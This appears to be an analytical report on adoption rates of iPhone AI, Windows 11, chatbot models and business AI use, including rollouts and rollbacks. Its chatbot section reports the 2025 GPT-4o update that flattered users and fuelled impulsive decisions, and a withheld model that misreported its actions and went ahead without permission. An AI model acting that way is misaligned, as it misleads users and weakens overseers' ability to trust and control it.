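| Permitted | 60% | Assumption |
| In use | 30% | Assumption, since Apple publishes no figure |
| Reach | 6% | About 70 million iPhones |

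The permitted share is based on the assumptions that a third of iPhones are in the EU or in China, where Apple is still waiting for regulators, and that some other owners speak a language Siri AI does not support. Apple launched Siri AI in English and added more languages with iOS 27.2 on 26 October.

The estimate of reach depends most on the guess about use. If 50% of those who could use Siri AI did so, reach would be 9%, and if 20% did, it would be 4%. Based on the other three shares alone, Siri AI is available on about 19% of iPhones, or some 235 million. A settlement in the EU would add about 40 million almost at once, because those phones already have the hardware and iOS 27. Approval in China would add about 70 million.

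Siri AI will become available on more iPhones even if nothing changes in the EU or China. By June 2027, about 55% of iPhones should be able to run it, and 86% of those should have iOS 27 if that version spreads like iOS 26. Siri AI would then be available on about 28% of iPhones.

### Assistants that run as ordinary apps

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app avoid most of these limits. The phone sends the user's words, voice or picture to the company's servers and shows the reply, so it needs little more memory than it would for a messaging app. In 2025 Google required only Android 10 and 2 GB of memory for Gemini. About 91% of Android devices had Android 10 or later that December, while 7.5% had the latest version. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people this way before Siri AI existed.

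Phone makers can also bring their own AI features to older phones by running them on servers. Samsung added AI features, many of them run on servers, to phones it had sold one or two years earlier. Gizmodo cited this example in 2024 when it asked why Apple would not offer cloud-based AI on older iPhones.

On an iPhone, though, an ordinary app cannot read messages in other apps or press their buttons. Someone with an iPhone 12 can ask ChatGPT almost anything, but has to paste in a friend's message to get help with a reply. Siri AI can find the message itself. The Commission wants Apple to give rival assistants this kind of access in the EU. A rival that runs on servers could then offer these functions on older iPhones too, unless access was limited to phones that can run Siri AI.

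## Windows PCs: hardware requirements and cautious IT departments

iOS 27 reached 60% of iPhones in less than three months. Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 as a free upgrade for Windows 10 PCs, but it took almost four years to reach half of the world's Windows PCs. Hundreds of millions of PCs did not meet its hardware requirements. Many others belonged to companies whose IT departments decide when to change the software.

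### From Windows 10 to Windows 11

Windows 11 officially requires a processor on Microsoft's approved list and a TPM 2.0, a security chip that keeps encryption keys out of reach of other software. According to TechSpot, these rules exclude most processors made before 2017, so some PCs became ineligible when they were five years old. Microsoft said it set the requirements for security and reliability, and that test PCs that didn't meet them had 52% more system crashes.

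Few companies hurried to install Windows 11. Three months after its release, it ran on 0.52% of 10 million devices checked by Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking companies' computers (Computer Weekly's *Sluggish adoption of Windows 11 with more devices on unsupported OSes*).

The table shows StatCounter's estimates, which are based on website visits, as reported in Thurrott's *Windows 11 Made Modest Usage Share Gains in October*, AleksandarK's *Windows 11 Gains 3% in OS Market Share* (2024), Komersant Ukrainian's *Windows 11 takes the lead* (2025) and WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026).

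| Month | Windows 11 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 16% | 71% |
| October 2023 | 26% | 69% |
| October 2024 | 36% | 61% |
| October 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| September 2026 | 71.5% | 28% |

Windows 11 gained 10 percentage points in its second year, while Windows 10 lost only two. Most of the gain came from Windows 7, which fell from 10.6% to 3.3%. People were probably replacing very old PCs with new ones that came with Windows 11, while owners of Windows 10 PCs stayed on Windows 10.

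If growth was steady in the first year, Windows 11 passed 10% around May 2022. It passed 50% in July 2025, about three years later. That is slower than the one year that counts as abrupt but faster than the four that count as gradual. PC replacement alone could have produced growth at this speed. Manufacturers sell roughly 230 million Windows PCs a year, or about 15% of the 1.5 billion in use. At that rate, a feature included in every new PC goes from 10% to 50% in 2.7 years if owners replace the oldest machines first, and in 3.9 years if they replace machines at random.

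Some owners upgraded, especially near the end of Windows 10 support. *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10* (Pippig, 2026) reports that Windows 11 had a billion users by late 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. Of that increase of about 310 million, at least 80 million must have come from upgrades to existing PCs. However, many companies had been installing Windows 10 on new PCs, which held Windows 11 back in earlier years.

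StatCounter's monthly figures are too erratic to show short-term changes. StatCounter put Windows 11's share at 50.7% in December 2025, 62.4% in January 2026 and 72.6% in February (Neowin's *Statcounter reports massive Windows 11 market share increase* (2026)), and at 68.9% in July (IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026)). The 22-point rise from December to February is too fast to have come from people replacing their PCs.

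Other counts from 2026 are broadly similar. HP said in May that about 30% of its PCs in use still ran Windows 10 (Windows Latest, 2026). Windows 11 passed 70% among users of the games service Steam in June (Hales, 2026, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*). Lansweeper found it on 78.8% of business PCs in July. Microsoft publishes no breakdown by version.

### The end of support

On 14 October 2025 Microsoft stopped sending free security fixes to most Windows 10 PCs. The approaching deadline seems to have persuaded more people to switch than four years of free upgrades had. According to Thurrott's *Windows 11 is Now The Most Popular Version of the OS* (2025), Windows 11's share rose from 37% to 52% between January and July 2025. A gain of that size had previously taken well over a year.

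Owners who wanted to stay on Windows 10 could sign up for Extended Security Updates, which fix security flaws but add no features. Companies pay $61 per PC for the first year, and the price doubles each year for up to three years (Microsoft's *Cost and coverage*), so all three years total $427 per PC. A company that joins in the second year must also pay for the first.

Home users have it much easier, since they can get the updates free by syncing their PC settings with Microsoft, or pay $30 once. The free offer was due to end in October 2026, but Microsoft edited a support page to extend it by a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. This weakened the pressure to leave Windows 10. In the Netherlands, Windows 10's share even rose slightly between May and June 2026, which *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026) attributes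 partly to the free updates.

Few companies seem to have paid. That article cites a Lansweeper finding that about 14% of Windows 10 devices had received the extended updates by mid-2026. Windows Latest reports the same figure as 14% of all PCs, which would mean that most Windows 10 machines were getting fixes. The first version is more likely, because Lansweeper also counted an average of 1,903 known security flaws on each Windows 10 device, compared with 652 on each Windows 11 device. Regular fixes would have kept that gap much smaller.

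### Which PCs could not upgrade

Estimates of how many PCs fail the requirements range from 43% to 3%, largely because they count different machines at different times.

An early Lansweeper test found that 43% of workstation processors did not meet Windows 11's requirements (BetaNews' *80 percent of businesses are not ready for Windows 11*). In 2025 the software company ControlUp put the figure at 13% of business PCs and a quarter of home PCs (Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*). That November Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, told investors that of about 1.5 billion PCs, 500 million could run Windows 11 but had not upgraded and another 500 million could not run it (heise online's *Windows 10*). Libeer, who writes for Lansweeper, gives the lowest figure in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (2026).

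| Estimate | PCs counted | Share that could not run Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Lansweeper, early test | Business workstations | 43% (processor only) |
| ControlUp, 2025 | Business PCs | 13% |
| ControlUp, 2025 | Home PCs | 25% |
| Dell, November 2025 | All PCs | 33% |
| Lansweeper, July 2026 | Business PCs still on Windows 10 | 2.8% |

Clarke's numbers are the least reliable. Clarke was quoting from memory, and the numbers imply that only 500 million PCs ran Windows 11, half the number of users Microsoft reported at about the same time. But the even split between PCs that could not upgrade and PCs that could but had not may be about right. If ControlUp's figures are correct and homes and businesses each own half of all PCs, 19% of PCs could not run Windows 11. Windows 10 was on 42% of PCs when support ended, so the other 23% could have upgraded.

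By mid-2026, hardware requirements explained very little of the remaining Windows 10 use in businesses. The 2.8% of Windows 10 machines that Lansweeper counted as ineligible for Windows 11 made up only about 0.5% of all business PCs. Companies had probably replaced most ineligible machines by then, since business PCs seldom stay in use for more than five or six years. Home PCs last longer, and nobody has a comparable count for them.

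Many of the "incapable" PCs could run Windows 11. Microsoft lets people install it manually on some PCs with unapproved processors, though it does not offer those PCs the upgrade automatically. Older Teslas, by contrast, are physically limited. Microsoft could have raised the capable share of PCs by tens of percentage points by relaxing a rule, with some loss of security.

Some owners also had less choice about upgrading than others. Windows 10 was still on 23% of devices in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 18% in manufacturing and 11% to 12% in technology and logistics. A hospital PC may control a laboratory instrument, and if the instrument's supplier has not certified it for Windows 11, upgrading the PC would put the instrument at risk. Small businesses still had Windows 10 on 21.4% of their PCs, compared with 16.6% at large ones. Esben Dochy of Lansweeper told Computer Weekly that small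 businesses get no bulk discounts and often have no dedicated IT staff.

### How a company handles updates

A home PC downloads Microsoft's monthly fixes and restarts itself at a quiet time. The owner can postpone this for only a few weeks. Owners had to accept the upgrade to Windows 11, however, and many ignored the offer for years.

In a company, the IT department decides what each PC installs and when. A change as large as Windows 11 usually goes through these steps:

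1. The department lists its PCs and programs and checks which ones meet the requirements.
2. It asks the suppliers of important programs whether they support the new version, and tests the programs that the company wrote itself.
3. It installs the new version on its own PCs, and then on those of a pilot group with people from every part of the business.
4. It widens the rollout in groups, often called rings, and pauses if the help desk gets too many complaints.
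5. It stops during freezes, periods when a failure would be especially expensive. Shops commonly freeze changes before Christmas, and accounting departments at the end of the financial year.

Suppose a company with 10,000 PCs spends four months on the first two steps and two on the pilot, then converts 500 PCs a week. The main rollout takes 20 weeks, so the whole project takes almost 11 months, or about a year with a six-week freeze. Downloading and installing the software takes an hour or two per PC.

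Monthly security fixes go through the same rings in one or two weeks, because attackers study each fix to find the flaw that remains in machines without it. Libeer describes how they do this by comparing Windows before and after the fix.

Microsoft sells versions of Windows for customers who want even less change. The Enterprise edition gets three years of fixes for each yearly version, one more than the Home and Pro editions. A long-term version for equipment such as medical scanners and cash machines gets fixes but no new features. Updates for the 2016 long-term version ended in October 2026, after ten years, according to Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (2026). A PC running that version could not get new Windows AI features.

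### The CrowdStrike failure

The American security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Customers could delay new versions of the program until they had tested them, but they had no such control over the small data files Falcon used to detect new attack methods. CrowdStrike sent these files to everyone at once because a delay would have left customers exposed.

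At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file to Windows machines. The file required Falcon, CrowdStrike's security program, to compare 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the last one, it read memory that it should not have touched. Most programs would have closed, but Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows itself crashed. The mismatch had not caused a crash before because earlier files never needed the 21st item, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool let the faulty file through.

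CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, an average of about 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows PCs, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Sending a corrected file was not enough, because the broken machines crashed while starting up, usually before they could connect to the network. Someone had to start each one in a special recovery mode, delete the faulty file and restart it. On machines with encrypted disks, they first had to type in a 48-digit key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed. Some machines recovered after being restarted as many as 15 times, because they happened to download the corrected file before crashing.

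At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million PCs would take more than 2 million hours, a year's work for about 1,200 people. CrowdStrike said about 97% of its Windows customers' machines were back online six days after the outage.

A staged rollout would have prevented nearly all of this. The machines failed as soon as they read the file, so sending it to 1% of them for an hour would have exposed the fault and limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. CrowdStrike now releases data files in stages, lets customers decide when to receive them, and checks that each file matches what the program supplies. Microsoft built a feature that lets a PC that cannot start download a repair. It also began requiring security companies to release updates gradually and working on a way for their programs to run outside the kernel.

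Even companies that had carefully tested each version of Falcon had computers crash, because the data file bypassed their rings. The failure is a good reason to insist on rings for every kind of update, including changes to AI models, but a weaker reason to stay on old software, since old software can have unrepaired flaws, as Windows 10 machines do.

### AI features that need a new PC

In May 2024 Microsoft introduced the label Copilot+ PC for machines that can run certain AI features without a data centre. A Copilot+ PC needs 16 GB of memory and a processor for AI calculations, called a neural processing unit (NPU), that performs at least 40 trillion operations a second. Almost no Windows PC sold before then qualifies. A PC without such an NPU is not eligible even if it has a powerful graphics card that can do far more calculations per second.

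The best-known of these features is Recall, which saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft postponed it in 2024 after security researchers showed how easily an intruder could read the saved data, and released a more secure version in April 2025. On company-managed PCs, Recall is absent unless the IT department adds it, so its permitted share there starts at zero.

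Published sales figures seldom count Copilot+ PCs separately. Microsoft said they made up 15% of premium laptops sold in the United States in the 2024 holiday season, a figure that leaves out cheaper laptops, desktops and sales in other countries. The research firm Gartner forecast in August 2025 that "AI PCs" would make up 31% of PC sales that year and 55% in 2026, but it counted any computer with an NPU, including Macs and Windows PCs far below Microsoft's Copilot+ threshold.

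Gartner's forecasts imply sales of about 220 million AI PCs in 2025 and 2026, on top of perhaps 40 million sold in 2024. If all 260 million were still in use, they would equal roughly 16% of the 1.6 billion active Windows PCs that Microsoft reports. If a third to a half of them met the Copilot+ requirements, Copilot+ PCs would make up roughly 5% to 8% of active Windows PCs.

The true figure may be lower, because a shortage of memory chips has raised PC prices. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reports that the average price rose by more than 18% in 2026. HP reported double-digit growth in its PC business and credited AI PCs for part of it, but Windows Latest described AI PCs as "not exactly booming".

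Even if every new Windows PC sold from January 2027 met the Copilot+ requirements, Copilot+ PCs would take another three to four years to make up half of the Windows PCs in use. It would take longer if manufacturers kept selling cheaper models without a fast NPU.

### AI features that run in the cloud

Microsoft's Copilot assistant needs none of this hardware, because its model runs in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft added it to Windows 11 by an update in September 2023 and began bringing it to Windows 10 two months later, so a ten-year-old laptop can use it. In October 2025 Microsoft also brought voice commands and Copilot Vision, which answers questions about what is on the screen, to PCs without this hardware, and said it wanted to make every Windows 11 PC an AI PC. Buyers therefore had less reason to pay for a Copilot+ PC.

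Features that run on the PC work offline, keep private data on the machine and cost the provider nothing per request. Ketan Patel, who runs HP's PC business, told investors that rising AI costs were leading many customers to move the work onto their own machines. If that continues, the NPU will matter more than it has so far.

For cloud features in companies, the IT department's permission matters more than the age of the PCs. Administrators can remove or block the Copilot app, and many first want to know where company documents would go and who could read them. That review may take as long as testing a new version of Windows. Once it is over, an administrator can change one setting and give Copilot to thousands of employees on the same day, including those whose PCs are too old for Windows 11.

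## Chatbots: changing the model for everyone at once

Chatbots, like Copilot, run in data centres, so their providers can change the model for all users with a server-side update. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of ChatGPT's main model to its users in about a day. Three days later it began withdrawing that version.

### How a provider replaces a model

A language model is a very large file of weights, plus the software that runs it. To introduce a new version, the provider loads the new file onto some of its servers and moves users' requests there in stages until the new version handles them all. The provider keeps the old file, so it can reverse the change by sending requests back to the old version. Both versions need servers during the change, so a provider short of computing capacity has to move more slowly.

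Some changes need no new file. The provider can edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that its software adds to the start of every conversation. It can also change how long the model works on an answer, or the rules for choosing between several models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before an update to ChatGPT. The company scored the new version on fixed sets of questions, tested whether it would help people do harm, and had experienced staff talk to it. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

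A small test group can reveal even rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the frequency). One per cent of 500 million weekly users would produce that many in less than a day if each had only one conversation a week. But the test won't help if nobody is looking for the fault or if users like it.

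### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version agreed with users far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days.

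OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update reached fewer than that, because some of them had chosen another model or did not open ChatGPT on those days. If half of them used the new version at least once, it reached 250 million people.

The fault got through because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and then used similar ratings to help decide whether it had passed its A/B test. None of the other tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test users liked it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own guidelines had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

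If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of users for those five days, it would have reached at most 25 million people and done less harm. But a slower rollout might not have exposed the fault, because the first people to try the flattering model liked it. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, would have crashed the first machines to receive it.

OpenAI promised afterwards that it would block a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

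### Noticing a fault takes longer than undoing it

The next table lists faults that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described publicly. The dates for OpenAI's two later faults come from its *Model Release Notes*, and those for Claude Code, a programming tool, come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Fault | Began | Company reversed it | Time |
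|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| A new version of OpenAI's o4-mini set off more content warnings | Early June 2025 | 6 June 2025 | Under a week |
| GPT-5.2 spent too little time on hard questions | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 days |
| Claude Code put less effort into answers by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost track of its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
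| Claude Code kept its answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

Once the companies decided to reverse a change, doing so took about a day. They spent most of the time in the last column noticing the fault, finding its cause or admitting that the change had been a mistake. Automated monitoring caught the o4-mini fault within a week because content warnings were easy to count.

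The Claude Code faults were harder to see. Only the tool around the model had changed, and each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed that it lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic said it would introduce such changes more gradually and wait longer before extending each one to more users.

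The table probably makes detection look quicker than it is, because it leaves out any faults that nobody has noticed yet.

A provider can undo a fault in a chatbot as quickly as it spread, because the fault is on the provider's own servers. After the GPT-4o update, for example, users did not have to repair their phones. But a rollback cannot undo what people did in the meantime, such as following bad advice or adding faulty code to a product.

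### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. As each consumer account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and the other older models. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period.

GPT-5 combined several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model that answered most questions and a slower one that reasoned at length before answering the hard ones. A router program chose between them for each request, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model.

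OpenAI had a good reason to do this. Its old menu listed confusing names, so many people stayed with GPT-4o, by then more than a year old. Even among paying users, who had access to better models, few used them. The router gave users a stronger model without their having to know it existed.

Many users objected. Some missed GPT-4o, which they used for creative writing, role play and emotional conversations. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others who had built work routines around a particular model. Still others disliked having a hidden program choose the model for them. Willison thought the router made answers much less predictable for experienced users.

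OpenAI gave way within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, who could also switch on o3 and GPT-4.1. Free users, the great majority, did not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4.5 only for Pro, a more expensive plan, because that model needed so many chips. VentureBeat reported that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again.

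OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is fewer than a million people, but only paying users could choose it, so probably about 2% of them did.

The people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the ones OpenAI had most reason to move off it. A few days before releasing GPT-5, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that a chatbot should be more careful with personal advice, but that people who already rely on it for such advice may feel a loss when it is suddenly removed.

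The same complaints came back in November 2026, when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 and some users said its successor, GPT-6.2, was worse, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

### Fixed versions for business customers

Companies also build models into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An insurer might have a model sort claims, using instructions the insurer has tested on thousands of old cases. A better model could still break this system if it formatted its answers differently.

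Businesses are also less likely to notice a change quickly. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses handed over whole tasks in 77% of their use of Claude through the API, while users of Claude's chat app did so in about half of conversations. When a program handles thousands of tasks and nobody reads each answer, a small change in the model's judgement could go unnoticed for a long time.

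Providers therefore let API customers request a fixed version of a model, which stays the same until the provider retires it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model in the API. ChatGPT subscribers get less time. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave them 30 days' notice of the removal of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, and again left the API unchanged. Large organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT sometimes get a few extra days. They kept GPT-5 until 19 February 2026, six days after other users lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

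Fixed versions are meant to slow the spread of a new model, much as IT departments delay a new version of Windows while they test it. People can keep using an old machine for decades, and Windows 10 still runs on PCs whose owners ignored the end of support. But a retired model stops working on its retirement date, so all its remaining users lose it on the same day.

### Three weeks without Claude Fable 5

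Customers who stay on a fixed version of a model still lose access if the provider has to withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a US government order that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

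Simon Willison, the programmer who had written about GPT-4o, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. He then got an error message directing him to an older model, Opus 4.8.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so this was probably the number of people who had access to it, not the number who had used it. The government issued the order after a report of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter to block the method, and that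 the government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, but customers who used it through other companies' cloud services had to wait longer.

For 19 days, the permitted share was zero everywhere, although nothing had changed on any user's device. The law firm Steptoe concluded that companies should not let anything critical depend on a single model. That costs money, because they have to test their systems with a second model too.

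### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

The number of people who use ChatGPT has grown twelvefold in about three years. The figures up to October 2025 come from Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and those for February and August 2026 come from CTV News. OpenAI gave the latest figure in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and according to Sacra, a product lead at the company repeated it on 2 November.

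| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Growth slowed after October 2025. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of that year but got there about seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). It then gained 200 million users in about two months. Unlimited text chats for free users, which the company introduced on 6 August (OpenAI, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026), may have helped.

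Google's Gemini app grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to 350 million in March 2025 and 650 million in October 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). It had 950 million in July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and passed 1 billion by late October, PPC Land reported.

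Appel and colleagues attribute AI's fast adoption to its usefulness, its ease of use and its reliance on existing digital infrastructure. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farms after reaching cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to spread from the first buyers to most homes. Those technologies needed power lines or expensive machines. A new ChatGPT user already had a phone or computer, an internet connection and usually an email account, and could start for free within minutes.

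Even so, the number of users has grown gradually. If there are about 5 billion smartphones in the world, as Counterpoint's figures for Samsung imply, ChatGPT's users passed 10% of that number in about March 2025 and had reached 24% by September 2026. At the same pace they would pass 50% in mid-2029, a little over four years after passing 10%, which is just slow enough to count as gradual. The climb would be shorter if the count included other chatbots or left out China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. It takes years for people to decide to try a chatbot and find a use for it, but once they are users, the provider can change their model in a day.

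### What the user counts leave out

ChatGPT's figures are for weekly users and Gemini's are for monthly users, so they are not comparable. Both also count someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who works with a chatbot all day. Google (2025) said that questions to the Gemini app had tripled in one quarter. The number of users had less than doubled in the seven months to October 2025, so the average user must have asked at least 60% more questions, an increase that user counts don't show.

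The counts also don't show what people do with a chatbot or where they live. In Appel and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations from August 2025, 36% were about computing and mathematics and 12% about education. Use per working-age person was 4.6 times the world average in Singapore and about a quarter of the average in India. Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT, and many of Claude's users are programmers, so these proportions may not hold for other chatbots.

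The biggest gap is that nobody can tell from a user count which model people have. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers, or about 6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in early December 2026 GPT-6.2 was reaching only subscribers on plans more expensive than Go, while Go subscribers and free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Administrators of business accounts could also restrict which models employees used.

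The capable share for GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT is close to 100%, but the permitted share is at most about 6%, or 70 million people, because OpenAI limits the model to certain plans. It could offer GPT-6.2 to the rest by changing the default for free users, as it did with Luna in August, if it had enough chips to run the larger model for all of them.

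## AI in firms: licences, use and reorganised work

An administrator can switch on Copilot for thousands of employees in an afternoon, but their work changes more slowly. Employees have to find out what the tool does well, and managers have to decide which jobs, approvals and records to rearrange around it. By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, but American workers spent only about 5% of their working hours using generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

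### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. It was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's results. The new wording therefore raised the figure by about seven points, as much as it grew over the next eleven months.

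The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) quotes the new text in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with this wording and 25.0% in the next, so the change does not seem to have confused many businesses.

Growth sped up during 2026. The share rose by 1.6 points in the 16 weeks to 8 March, by 2.8 points in the next 16 weeks, and by 2.9 points in the 14 weeks after that.

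These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the share of firms using AI takes to rise from 10% to 50%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the older, narrower measure grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a starting level of about 5.7%. If the broader question would have given a proportionally higher answer in September 2024 too, the share passed 10% at about that time. It would pass 50% in early 2029 at the fastest pace of 2026, about 11 points a year, or at the end of 2029 at the average pace since November 2025. Either pace implies a gradual rise, taking more than four years.

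Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison's average of the six latest surveys is 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for each size group with fewer than 50. Use varies even more by industry. In May 2026 about 40% of information businesses, such as publishers and software companies, used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

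Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, estimated that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Its survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and asks about specific technologies, such as text analysis and image recognition, so its figure is not directly comparable with the American one.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of workers usually give higher figures than surveys of firms. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since August 2024, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results.

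The table compares this survey with others. Allen reports the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives. The Census Bureau also has a household survey, and CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reports its results. The Gallup poll comes from The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), and the last row comes from Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*.

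| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, Census Bureau, November 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| US executives, Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Their firm uses AI (larger firms count for more) | 78% |
| US workers, Harvard tracker, August 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 40.5% |
| US workers, Census Bureau, August 2026 | AI on the job | 55% |
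| US workers, Gallup, early 2026 | AI at least a few times a year | 50% |
| US workers, Pew, September 2025 | At least some of their work is done with AI | 21% |

Much of the gap between 25% and 78% comes from counting firms instead of the people who work in them. Allen shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If all these large firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% by number of firms and 56% by employment.

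Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using Census Bureau data for the winter of 2025–26, that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Even 32% is far below the executives' 78%. Allen suggests that executives may know more about what their firms do, and may also feel pressure to report AI use. The Census data have a weakness too, since only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded.

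Workers can also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. In the same Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function.

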